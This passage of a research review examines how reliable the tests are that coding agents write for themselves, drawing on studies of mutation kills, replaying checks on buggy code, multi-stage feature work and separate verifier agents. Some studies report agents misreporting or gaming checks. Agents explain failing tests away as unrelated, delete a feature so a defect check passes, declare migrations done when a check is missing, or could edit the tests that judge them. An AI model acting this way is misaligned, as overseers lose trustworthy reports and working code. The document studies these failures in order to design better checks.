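The researchers made the mutants narrow on purpose, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test, out of a typical 679. Many real faults would break more behaviour and be easier to notice, so the mutation scores don't measure the share of real bugs that agents would catch. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can write tests with the right expected results and leave much of the specification unchecked. Konstantinou and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem in models that had seen faulty code, which wrote tests with inputs that could reveal the fault but with the wrong expected results.

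### Suites that fail correct code

A self-written suite can also reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests for requests in the BOBA experiment from the specification alone. Each model wrote eight suites for one request per project. The researchers ran the suites on the developers' correct implementation and, where the model had also produced wrong implementations of the same request, on those:

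| Model | Suites that passed the correct code | Suites that failed wrong code | 95% interval for wrong code | Projects with wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 1.0% to 28.9% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 67.0% to 97.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 42.5% to 92.7% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 23.3% to 78.3% | 10 |

For three of the four models, more than half of the suites failed correct code. Some of these failures may come from broken tests, since between 11% and 24% of the suites could not run. A suite may also require a detail that the request leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message.

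These figures look much worse than the 88% to 96% validity in TestSuiteBench, but TestSuiteBench counts individual tests, while here a single bad test makes the whole suite fail. If each test has a 95% chance of being valid and errors are independent, a suite of 20 tests has a 36% chance of passing correct code. An unattended loop usually runs until all tests pass, so the figures for whole suites are the relevant ones.

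The rates for wrong code vary from 13% to 84% and come from very few projects. Taken at face value, Fable 5's suites passed 87% of Fable 5's own wrong code but only 56% of the developers' correct code. If 80% of the code were correct, a pass from such a suite would lower the chance that a given piece of code is correct from 80% to about 72%, while a pass from one of GLM-5.2's suites would raise it to about 91%. Seven projects are far too few to conclude that Fable 5's tests are misleading, and the two rates come from different sets of projects. But one would expect this pattern if the model's tests and its code came from the same misunderstanding.

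When a test fails on correct code, the agent has to decide whether to change the code or the test. Changing the code may introduce a fault, but if the agent changes tests freely, a failing test becomes much less useful as a warning.

### Revising the code and the tests together

In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes this decision repeatedly. It writes tests for a missing function, writes the function, runs the tests, and then revises the tests, the function or both for up to ten rounds. It never sees the project's own tests, which determine whether the function is correct. The agent attempted 455 functions from eight Python projects and failed on 22% of them with GPT-5-mini, 9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 41% with Qwen3-Coder-30B.

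In most of these failures, the final code passed the agent's own tests, so the tests gave no warning that it was wrong. This is partly because the agent tends to keep working while its tests fail, so the faults that remain at the end are mostly ones its tests don't catch. The result therefore does not show that most passing code was wrong.

Yu and colleagues ran the tests from these failures on the projects' correct code. Some suites passed, so their expected results were right, but they had no test that could distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Others failed, so their expected results were wrong. Both problems appeared with all three models.

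Yu and colleagues found that only 3% to 8% of the failures, depending on the model, came from the agent changing good tests to fit bad code or changing correct code to satisfy a wrong test. Forbidding the agent to edit its tests would therefore have prevented few failures. A version of the agent that could not revise its tests after the first draft solved fewer tasks with every model, probably because it could not correct its early mistakes.

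### What writing the tests first gains

Programmers have long recommended test-driven development, which means writing tests before code. An agent can do this too, or a separate agent can write the tests from the request without seeing the code. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, writing tests in a fresh conversation from the description alone raised fault detection from 14% to 25%. The advantage remained when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer. On one set of simple problems, tests written from the vaguer descriptions still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code.

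That is a large improvement for little effort, and a strong reason to keep the code hidden from whoever writes the tests. A new conversation with the same model is enough to do this, although, as with judges, the model may misread the request in the same way again.

Writing tests before code also seems to help the agent produce better code. On a set of 224 programming puzzles, Yu and colleagues found that telling a model to design tests before writing its solution raised its success rate by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. Their full agent gained more. It completed 78% of the missing functions with GPT-5-mini, compared with 61% for a widely used simple agent, and the gains with the other two models were 6 to 7 points. Most of the benefit came from running and revising the tests over several rounds, since writing tests first without revising them helped only a little. These gains are a good reason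 to let agents write tests, but they measure how often the final code was correct. Anyone running an agent in a loop also needs to know how much to trust a pass.

Adding tests written by other companies' models helps only a little. Egashira and colleagues found that Opus 5's suite killed 54% of mutants, and that adding the suites from Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. The other 41% survived all three. A team may do better by giving one strong model more time or by improving the specification.

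The specification made the largest difference in their study. For 30 programs that their developers had documented extensively, Sol wrote one test suite from that documentation and another from the benchmark's detailed specification. The suites based on the documentation killed 4.0% of the mutants, and those based on the specification killed 25.5%. The benchmark's specifications describe every behaviour that the reference tests check, so they left Sol much less to decide about what each program should do.

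## What a passing self-written test shows during real tasks

In most of the experiments on test suites, the agent's task was to write tests. An agent fixing a bug or adding a feature tests more casually. It edits some code, runs a short script or a few of the project's existing tests, and moves on. In an unattended loop, these checks may be the only evidence that the work is finished.

Suppose version A of the bill splitter is in use and a customer complains about a missing cent. The agent changes the code and then checks that 900 split among 3 gives 300 each. The check passes, but it would have passed before the change too.

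### Replaying each check on the buggy code

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol fix 110 reported bugs from 64 open-source projects and recorded the checks it ran after its first change to the code. They separated the agent's test code from its changes to the program so they could run each check on three versions of the project: the original buggy code, the agent's version at the time of the check, and the developers' fix.

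A check that passed for the agent can then have one of four results. In the examples below, the buggy code is version A, the developers' fix is version C, and the agent has written version B, which wrongly charges the extra cent to the last payer:

| Example of a check | Buggy code (A) | Agent's version (B) | Developers' fix (C) | Share of passing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 among 3 gives shares that add up to 1000 | fails | passes | passes | 39.5% |
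| 1000 among 3 gives 333, 333, 334 | fails | passes | fails | 14.5% |
| 900 among 3 gives 300, 300, 300 | passes | passes | passes | 44.8% |
| With 1000 among 3, the first payer owes 333 | passes | passes | fails | 1.2% |

The shares come from 2,548 checks that passed, gave the same result when repeated, and could run on the other two versions. The checks in the last two rows make up 46.0% of the total. They pass whether or not the reported bug is still there, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the agent has fixed it.

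Such checks can still show that a change hasn't broken something else. A careful programmer would run them too, so the 46.0% alone doesn't indicate bad testing. The problem is when an agent has only these checks. In 23.8% of the runs without researcher intervention, the agent submitted its work with passing checks that would all have passed on the buggy code too. In another 72.9% of the runs without intervention, at least one check failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's version.

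Even that kind of check can be wrong. Xu and Wu found 1,377 checks that separated the buggy code from the agent's version, and 26.9% of those failed on the developers' fix. Some probably expected the wrong behaviour, as in the second row of the table. Others may have required details that the bug report didn't specify. A team that kept either kind as a permanent test would reject correct code.

Even the check in the first row, which gets the best result in this scheme, detects the reported fault but misses the faulty repair in version B.

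Older agents had more trouble detecting even the reported fault. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) studied runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*. Two of the agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, wrote tests to reproduce each bug, but these triggered it in only 41% to 57% of tasks. Between 17% and 30% of patches from SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, passed the agent's reproduction test but failed the real tests, compared with only 4% to 5% from Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps.

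### Telling the agent that its test would have passed anyway

An agent fixing a bug has the buggy code but not the developers' fix, so Xu and Wu tested whether agents would find better evidence if they learned the results of running their checks on the buggy code.

The agent attempted each task twice under each of three conditions. In the first, it worked without interruption. In the second, when a check passed, it got a reminder that a pass may cover only part of the reported problem. In the third, a program immediately replayed the passing check on the buggy code and told the agent the result, for example that the check "also passes on the original buggy version". The messages in the last two conditions were similar in length and tone, so comparing them isolates the effect of the replay result.

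| | No message | Reminder | Replay result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which every passing check also passed on the buggy code | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Runs with a check that separated the buggy code from the agent's version | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Bugs fixed | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The replay result reduced submissions with inadequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 12.9. Before the experiment, Xu and Wu had chosen 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice, so the benefit is probably real but may be too small to meet that threshold. The replays were quick, taking a median of 11 seconds per run.

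The effect may also depend on the model. On 20 of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra submitted work with inadequate evidence in 40.5% of runs without messages. The reminder lowered this rate by 7.5 points, and adding the replay result had no detectable further effect. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to plan first and verify its work before submitting, the rate was 8.3% without messages, which left little to improve. Twenty tasks are too few to say much about either case.

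The replay result did not detectably change the share of bugs fixed. The share was 0.5 percentage points higher with the replay result than with the reminder, with an interval from 3.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher. This rules out a large improvement, but a small one would have been very hard to detect. The replay result improved the evidence in about 8 runs out of 100. If the agent's patch was wrong in half of those, and the better check led it to repair every one, the share of bugs fixed would rise by about 4 points, which is still inside the interval.

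Most likely, the agent often wrote a better test for a patch it already had, and the patch passed. Such a test would not help fix the bug, but it would still help someone decide whether to accept the patch. Xu and Wu have some evidence for this. They built a statistical model to predict which runs had fixed their bug. Using only facts about the task, the model ranked a successful run above a failed one 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When they added the kinds of check the agent had run, this rose to 69%. Part of the gain may come from bugs that are easy both to test and to fix. The experiment also never rejected a patch for poor evidence, so it did not test whether doing so would make accepted patches more reliable.

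Success rates hardly change even when agents can't run tests at all. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 attempt 200 bugs with and without permission to run the project's code. Without it, the agents fixed 1.25 percentage points fewer bugs on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, each agent attempted two sets of only 100 bugs, and only one of the four resulting comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

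When an agent failed to fix a bug under both conditions but had run tests after editing the code, the tests it chose had passed at least once in 81% of cases for Claude Code and in every case for Codex. A wrong patch therefore usually passes some test, but these figures don't measure how often a passing patch is wrong, because they cover only failures and count a single pass at any point in the run.

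### Asking for more tests, or fewer

If an agent's tests improved its work, one might expect the models that write the most tests to solve the most problems. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found no such pattern. Their 5,000 runs include 3,000 in which six models attempted the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with a simple program called mini-SWE-agent. Its prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model:

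| Model | Issues for which it wrote a test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

These models differ in many other ways, so the table cannot show what the tests contributed. Chen and colleagues therefore reran four of the models, this time telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file and Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any.

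When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 went from no test file to at least one on 93.2% of the 500 issues, but it solved 359 issues both with and without the request. Gemini went from 371 solved issues to 366. Kimi, with fewer tests, went from 317 to 304, and DeepSeek from 300 to 291. None of these changes was statistically significant.

GPT-5.2 solved the same number of issues with both prompts, but it solved 27 only with the new prompt and another 27 only with the old one. Much of this difference could be chance, because each model attempted each issue only once per prompt and agents often get different results from identical instructions. The results therefore don't establish that tests help on some issues and hurt on others.

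The results are also compatible with a real loss from writing fewer tests. Kimi's 95% interval runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 points better, and DeepSeek's from 5.8 worse to 2.2 better. Both models solved fewer issues but used far fewer tokens. Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens per issue, which may be a good trade for someone who can check the result another way.

Another reason not to conclude that the tests were worthless is that the study counted only new test files. It did not count runs of the project's existing tests or one-line commands that try out a function. GPT-5.2 almost certainly did some of this uncounted testing, since Lin and colleagues found an average of two test commands per issue in 115 public runs of the same model with the same program.

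Many of the test files also served to display values from the running program. In the five models that wrote enough test files to analyse, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print such values and 8,796 assertions, which are statements that fail if a condition is false. An agent working on the bill splitter might write a file that splits 1000 among 3 and prints the result. With version A, the output is 333, 333, 333. The script contains no expected result, so it can't fail unless the code crashes. The model has to check the output to find that the shares add up to 999 instead of 1000.

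Printing values is a sensible way to find out what unfamiliar code does, and it may well help an agent choose the right repair. However, the model still has to judge whether the printed values are right, and that judgment has all the weaknesses of a model judge's verdict.

The number of issues solved does not measure how well an agent's own tests catch mistakes. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent's programs passed every hidden test suite. One program correctly tied certain keys to the user who had created them, but the agent's own tests never checked this. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the keys to the login session instead, all the agent's tests still passed.

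### Adding to a feature without hearing about mistakes

The most direct way to judge a passing test is to see how often the code that passes it is correct. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this in a setting very close to an unattended loop. It took 73 features from the histories of open-source projects and divided each into 2 to 10 stages, in the order developers had extended it. In one example, the first stage adds a function that starts a task, the second adds a function that also waits for the task to finish, and the third lets users supply files.

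An agent receives a detailed specification for one stage at a time and can run any checks it likes. When it finishes, the researchers run hidden tests but never show the agent the results. The agent then gets the next specification and continues from its own code, including any mistakes. Ten agents each attempted all 263 stages, for a total of 2,630 attempts.

The agents' final test run passed in 73.8% of stages. This is how often their code met the hidden tests for the new behaviour:

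| | All stages | Stages that ended with the agent's tests passing |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a successful stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A passing self-test raised the chance that the code was correct by only one or two percentage points in each row, so it did almost nothing to separate good code from bad. After an earlier mistake, that chance had already fallen to 22.6%, and a pass raised it to 24.5%. A pass was about as informative after a mistake as before one.

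The agents' tests can also be scored as a judge. The published percentages imply that the final tests passed for about 77% of the correct stages and about 70% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of roughly 0.07. Claude Opus 5.5 had a J of 0.15 as a reviewer in the BOBA experiment, though on different tasks. The best agent in FeatureArc also used Opus 5.5, and its tests were no better at separating correct code from wrong code. Its code was correct in 68.6% of stages that ended with passing tests and 68.1% of those that ended with failing ones.

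As in the TDD-Agent experiment, these figures leave out any errors that the tests had already helped the agent fix. But a loop decides whether to accept the work at the end of the stage, and by then a pass gave little further information about whether the code was correct.

A passing self-test can seem more reliable in a study where more of the code is correct. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) followed the open model Qwen3.6-27B as it worked on issues from SWE-bench Verified. They counted a run of the project's test commands as a self-test, so the project's developers had probably written most of the tests. The agent saw such a test pass in 414 runs, and in 289 of them (70%) its patch at that moment also passed the hidden tests. However, about 70% of all the model's runs on these issues produced a correct patch at some point. The two figures come from partly different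 sets of runs, but they suggest that here too a passing self-test added little to what the agent's overall success rate would have predicted.

In the same 414 runs, the agent ran 18 more commands on average after its own test first passed. Of the 125 patches that were wrong at that point, only 3 were right at the end. Yang and colleagues later found that their original scoring had missed some changes in the final patches, so the true number may be a little higher than 3.

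### Mistakes that later stages inherit

In FeatureArc, an undetected mistake also damages later work. Pooled across agents, 62.7% of first stages succeeded, but only 28.5% of whole features worked at the end. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%.

Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature to check whether failures cluster on some features simply because those features are harder. Agents whose previous stage had succeeded passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for agents whose previous stage had failed. Stronger agents are more likely to have succeeded at the previous stage, which may account for some of the gap. But when the researchers traced the causes of failure in later stages, they found that 72.9% of the failures came wholly or partly from a defect left by an earlier stage.

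In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent showed no sign of being aware of the earlier error. It noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. The agents could evidently fix many of their mistakes once they found them, but their tests rarely checked earlier stages.

Three language models assigned these labels by reading the records of each run. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of 180 stages without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them on awareness in 56 of the 60 cases where the label applied.

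### Tests that cover every requirement

The agents' tests may have been too sparse. The specifications list acceptance criteria, and the agent's checks exercised all of them in 68.4% of stages. The code passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of those stages, compared with 42.1% when the checks exercised only some of the criteria. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage, the gap between testing all the criteria and testing only some was 12 points, while the gap between passing and failing the final test was only 5. Whether an agent had tested every criterion was therefore a better guide to correctness than whether its last test passed.

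Still, 45% of the stages with full coverage failed. Many of these failures came from an earlier mistake, but 239 had no earlier failed stage and ended with passing tests that covered every criterion. In just over half of those 239, the agent had used the wrong logic or misread the specification. In another quarter, it had missed a case or implemented only part of the behaviour. A test written from the same understanding as the code can exercise the right requirement and still expect the wrong result.

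This also happens outside ordinary software development. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 agent-written programs that simulate stress in physical structures, all of which had failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of them, the program and the calculation the agent used to check it shared an error or an unvalidated assumption.

Unfair hidden tests, meaning those that demand things an agent could not infer from the specification or the existing code, appear to explain few of these failures. Wang and colleagues sampled 60 of the 239 stages and examined the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet in each. The specifications stated it explicitly in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. These classifications relied on the judgment of the benchmark's first author.

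Some of the failures were less serious, however. In 18.1% of the stages that failed the tests for new behaviour, the hidden tests would not compile with the agent's code, often because a function had the wrong name or the wrong kind of argument. An agent's own tests will miss a wrong function name if they use the same name. The error matters because other code may rely on the specified name, but a person could correct it in a minute.

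### Failing tests that agents explain away

In 367 stages, the agent stopped even though its last test run had failed. In 321 of these, it said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Sometimes this was probably true, since the code passed the hidden tests in 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test. The agent could have checked by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

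Xu and Wu automated the same replay to find passing tests that would also have passed before the change. Here, it would show whether a failing test already failed before the change. A loop could easily run this comparison itself instead of relying on the agent's explanation. In later stages, though, the starting code is the agent's own, so a test that already failed there may be failing because of one of the agent's earlier mistakes. The fact that a failure already existed is therefore not always a good reason to ignore it.

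### How the three designs fit together

The three main experiments measure different things. Xu and Wu measured whether individual checks could detect a known bug, which requires both the buggy code and an accepted fix. Chen and colleagues measured whether asking for more or fewer test files changes how many issues an agent solves. Wang and colleagues measured how often code that passes the agent's own tests is correct, which is what someone running a loop most needs to know.

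Their results are consistent. Agents can often solve a problem without writing new tests, so the number of test files is a poor indicator of code quality. Agents also tend to stop with passing tests whether their code is right or wrong, so a final pass is weak evidence that the code is correct. The content of the tests is more informative. Runs with checks that could detect the reported bug were more likely to have fixed it, and stages whose checks covered every criterion were more likely to be correct.

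Passing tests may deserve somewhat more trust after a bug fix than after new work, because a bug report usually describes a specific failure that the agent can reproduce. The agent can easily check the test by running it on the old code, where a pass means that the test does not detect the bug.

For a new feature, replaying the test on the old code is much less useful. Suppose the project has no bill splitter. The agent writes version B and a test that expects 333, 333, 334. The test fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist, and passes on the new code. A test that correctly expects 334, 333, 333 would also fail on the old code, so the replay cannot show which expectation is right.

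## When a check from the environment adds assurance

An agent may write version B along with a test that expects 333, 333, 334. An example in the request could show that the extra cent belongs to the first payer, and so could an older program that splits bills correctly or a complaint from a customer who paid too much. Checks based on such sources can expose mistakes the agent doesn't know it has made.

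### Four conditions

So far, a grounded check has meant one that actually runs and whose expected result comes from a source that the agent did not write and cannot change. Such a check may still miss the fault in question, so the full definition has four conditions:

- The check really ran, on the version of the code that the loop is about to accept.
- Its expected result comes from outside the agent.
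- It would fail on the wrong code in question.
- The agent cannot alter the check or exempt its code from it.

Running a test satisfies only the first of these. The agent's test above runs faithfully, but the agent chose the expected list and can change it at any time. That test passes on version B and fails on the correct version C. A developer's test that splits 900 among 3 has a trustworthy expected result, and the loop can lock the test file, but versions A and B both pass it.

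A check for a defect can also pass because the agent deleted the feature that contained it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave agents 25 proposed changes to projects, each containing a defect, and asked them to fix any problems the change introduced. Working alone, Claude Fable deleted the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, and Claude Sonnet did so in 31. A check that looked only for the defect would have passed those runs. When an external checker also reported removed features, deletions fell to 0 for Fable and 2 for Sonnet. Turning off only the deletion check left about as many defects in the code as keeping it on, so the deletion check's effect was to turn deletions into repairs.

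The loop has to control the agent's access to files to keep a check out of its reach, because telling the agent not to edit the tests may not be enough. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), in which Claude Code writes prompts for other agents, makes the visible tests read-only. It keeps the hidden tests on a separate storage volume that the agent's container never loads, and runs them in another container after the agent has finished.

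### The tool's output and the agent's report of it

The output of a test command is evidence about the code. If the agent later writes "all tests pass", that is only a claim, which may be mistaken or refer to an earlier version of the code.

assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* began with such a claim. An agent's report on a large project said that a migration was finished, but code from the old version remained. To study this kind of mistake, the researchers gave agents a finished reorganization of real code with one of its checks missing, together with the log of the session that had supposedly approved it. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the missing check.

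Agents restored the check in all 36 sessions where the reorganization had only moved code to new files, but in only 8 of the 74 where it had rewritten 2,782 lines. They often declared the work complete without restoring it. The two tasks differ in several ways, so the study doesn't show exactly why the rewrite was harder. But running the hidden test would have exposed the omission every time, whatever the agent reported.

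A loop should therefore run the final check itself and read the exit code, as a Stop hook script can. It should also record which command ran and on which version of the code. Real output from the wrong command, such as one that tests only one file, can mislead as much as a false summary.

### What running code adds by itself

Execution does not seem to be the main source of assurance, because agents that can run code do little better than agents that cannot. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex each fixed almost the same number of bugs whether or not they could run the project's code. A much weaker agent, OpenCode with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fixed 10% of the bugs in both cases.

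Only 11% of the weak agent's failures had passed the tests it chose to run, compared with most or all of Claude Code's and Codex's. The weak agent's tests often exposed mistakes that it could not repair. The mistakes that remained in the strong agents' code were rarely exposed by their own tests. Execution helps only when the check fails on the mistake and the model can use that failure to repair it.

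*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) similarly found that small code models did better when they started afresh with no feedback than when they tried to repair their code using the results of running it. For the smallest models, the feedback was harmful.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared kinds of feedback on 15 hard programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4 as both author and reviewer. The first attempts solved 10 or 11 tasks. The total rose to 13 when the reviewer saw only the code, stayed at 13 when it also saw warnings from a linter (a program that flags suspicious code without running it), and reached 14 when it saw error messages from tests. Each kind of feedback was run only once, so a difference of one task means very little. Feedback from execution used about 2,600 tokens per task instead of 7,100.

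Some papers report far larger gains from systems built around running code. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, *AgentForge* (2026) resolved 40% of the issues, 26 percentage points more than a single agent. But it also divided the work among several specialised agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running code.

A more informative comparison, in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), kept test execution and changed how the agent prepared its tests. The agent resolved 61% of issues when it wrote and ran tests directly, and 68% when it first had to reason about the inputs and expected outputs. The expected outputs still came from the agent, but it had worked them out more carefully.

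### Where the expected result can come from

The common kinds of outside check differ mainly in who or what supplies the expected result. This is how versions A and B fare on an example of each, assuming that the older splitter follows the rule:

| Check | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker: the result is a list of whole numbers | passes | passes |
| Existing regression test: 900 among 3 gives 300 each | passes | passes |
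| Reproduction of a complaint: 1000 among 3 must add up to 1000 | fails | passes |
| Comparison with the older splitter on random totals | fails | fails |
| Property: the shares always add up to the total | fails | passes |
| Property: no share exceeds the one before it | passes | fails |
| End-to-end run: three people pay a bill of 1000 and the app marks it paid | fails | passes |
| Measurement in use: money received matches the bills | fails | passes |

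**Compilers and type checkers** check code against the rules of the language and the types the program declares. The language rules come from outside the agent, but the agent often writes the type declarations. These tools catch a missing function or a word where a number belongs, but they cannot detect code that implements the wrong rule. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026) describes a study of decompilation, the process of turning a finished program back into source code. When the methods relied on compilation alone, 99% to 100% of their output compiled, but only 32% to 42% ran correctly. Feedback from running the code raised the share that ran correctly to between 43% and 50%.

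**Existing regression tests** check behaviour the project already had against expected results written by its developers. They address a common problem, since more than a third of the agents' first failures in the BOBA experiment involved breaking only earlier behaviour. They don't cover new features, and they can preserve old mistakes. If the project had always used version B and somebody had copied its output into a test, that test would reject version C. Agents can often edit these files too, so the loop should restore the originals before the final run.

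**A reproduction of a reported bug** gets its expected result from the person who reported it. The customer who noticed the missing cent didn't say who should pay it, so version B passes. Someone also has to confirm that the test fails before the repair, and agents tend to skip this step. *TDD inside the agent loop*, a small trial of test-driven development, describes agents that wrote the code first or never confirmed that a new test failed.

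**Differential testing** runs the new program and an older or reference program on the same inputs and compares the results. The reference supplies an answer for any input, so the loop can try thousands. With three payers, two thirds of totals leave a remainder, and A and B both disagree with a correct splitter on all of them. A run of ten random totals would miss the fault about once in 59,000 runs. But the comparison cannot detect an error that the reference shares, and it reports intended changes as failures.

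An agent may even write the tests, as long as the expected answers come from the reference program. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026. Agents get a compiled program that they can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. An agent wrote the grading tests, but each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. The dummy check is weak, since a program that does nothing also fails the test with 900 cents. Four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to probe the original program.

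**Property-based testing** starts with a statement that must hold for every input, and a library then generates inputs to look for a counterexample. The expected result comes from whoever states the property. The request requires the shares to add up to the total, for example. Testing that property exposes version A's fault as soon as the library tries a total that doesn't divide evenly, but even a million inputs would not expose version B, because its shares always add up. The rule that no share may exceed the one before it catches B but misses A. An agent that had misread the request could easily state that rule backwards and then reject version C.

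**End-to-end runs** use the whole application as a customer would. The expected result is what the customer should see, according to the request or a product description. These runs use the real splitter, so they catch faults that a mock would hide, including badly connected components. With version A, the bill stays one cent short and the app never marks it paid. With version B, everything looks normal unless the run also checks each person's share. They miss anything that happens outside the chosen path or that the customer can't see.

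**Measurements in use** compare the running system with facts such as the money in the bank. With three payers and evenly spread totals, version A loses one cent per bill on average, so after 10,000 bills the accounts would be about 10,000 cents short. With version B the accounts balance, and only individual customers could notice the fault. Measurements can also reveal problems that ordinary tests don't check for, such as slow responses. However, they reveal a fault only after users have met it, and they cover only situations that have occurred. *Who Verifies the Builder?* recommends turning each incident that contradicts an earlier assumption into a new requirement to check.

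### Asking an agent to test better

Most of these techniques are well known. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), Dan Luu told Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to use them while implementing the Zstd compression format in Rust. According to Luu's description of the setup in an earlier experiment, agents worked from the written standard, without access to the internet or the tests that would grade them.

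Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no advice about testing, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as "Use property-based testing". Luu ran each version 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at very high effort. A version's score was the share of its runs that passed every hidden test. No version did dramatically better than the rest, and the version with no advice scored above average. "Make no mistakes", which Luu included as a joke, did about as well as no advice.

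Luu then looked at what the agents had done:

| Instruction | What happened in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Differential testing | 135 runs did something like it, but none compared two full implementations, and agents tended to write the same bug twice |
| QuickCheck, a property-testing library | 63 runs checked only one property |
| Fuzzing (testing with random inputs) | Most inputs were invalid, so the program just rejected them. Ten runs generated structured inputs, and about half of those found real bugs |
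| Test-driven development | Agents wrote twice as many tests but were more likely to leave out hard cases |
| Audit the code afterwards | 152 runs did so, often repeating the original mistake |

The tests often used inputs that could not expose the likely faults. Zstd can divide data into four streams, and agents tested this feature with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up their order would pass. The format also requires reversing the order of some bits. Agents often got this wrong and then tested it with palindromes, which read the same in reverse.

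The prompts also gave the agents no new source of expected results. Differential testing works when a trusted program supplies them, but these agents had to write the second program themselves. The experiment therefore shows that naming a technique does little, not that the technique is weak. The two prompts that led agents to proptest, another property-testing library, scored well above average, and the library sometimes found real bugs.

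The best score came from a short set of instructions in which Luu asked agents to list likely mistakes and find inputs that give different results under the right and wrong readings. Even so, one agent correctly identified the bit order as risky, then tested it with a palindrome, which reads the same in either order. Luu warns against reading much into the ranking, and the experiment used one model and mainly one task. Results were similar with 40 runs per prompt on IMAP, an email protocol.

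Anthropic's Claude Code team recommends several of the same techniques. Osmani (2026) says in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. He advises investing in end-to-end tests first, along with property tests and, for migrations, differential tests that use the old system as the oracle. This is a vendor's account of its own practice, and it does not compare teams or agents with and without these tests.

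Osmani's advice is more specific than Luu's prompts. For end-to-end tests, he suggests giving the agent tools to start, operate and inspect the real application, and a list of its features with the expected result of each. For differential tests, he recommends random inputs or a sample of real traffic, and a list of approved differences. Tests must also give the same result each time, because an agent that meets unreliable tests may learn to rerun them instead of fixing the code. In a companion essay, *Agentic Verification*, Osmani (2026) adds that generated inputs stop the agent from relying on examples that suit its own logic, and concedes that end-to-end tests are slower and less reliable than small ones.

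Luu's experience supports building this structure in advance. He finds that agents add reasonable tests once a person has helped set up a good framework, though this is his impression and was not part of the experiment.

Osmani overstates how hard end-to-end tests are to fool. He argues that a feature either works or doesn't, but Version B would pass an end-to-end test that checked only whether the bill was paid. A program that reverses the bits wrongly in both directions would likewise satisfy his example of a good property, that encoding and then decoding a value returns the original.

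### Giving the tests to another agent

When no older program or worked example exists, a team can have one agent write the code and another write the tests. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests detected more faults when the test writer could not see the code.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* tested the arrangement on three services with 46 planted faults, using an analysis plan fixed beforehand. A verifier working in a fresh conversation detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The verifier occasionally wrote a test that expected the wrong result. Using another company's model as the verifier did not increase detection, so the gain seems to have come from hiding the builder's work rather than from changing the model.

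The same paper gives rules for keeping the roles separate. The verifier writes tests from the specification before seeing the code. It cannot change those tests later, but it may add more after reading the code. When a test fails, the builder receives the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement that behaviour violates, but not the test itself. Withholding the test makes it harder for the builder to tailor the code to it. The verifier never repairs the code, because it would then be checking its own work.

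*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* uses a similar design, in which the tester receives a compiled version of the code and sends back only written feedback and the names of failed tests. Only the tester can approve the final submission. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) applies the idea to building a benchmark. One group of agents writes the tests and another writes the reference solution. The two groups usually use models from different families, and neither can see the other's work.

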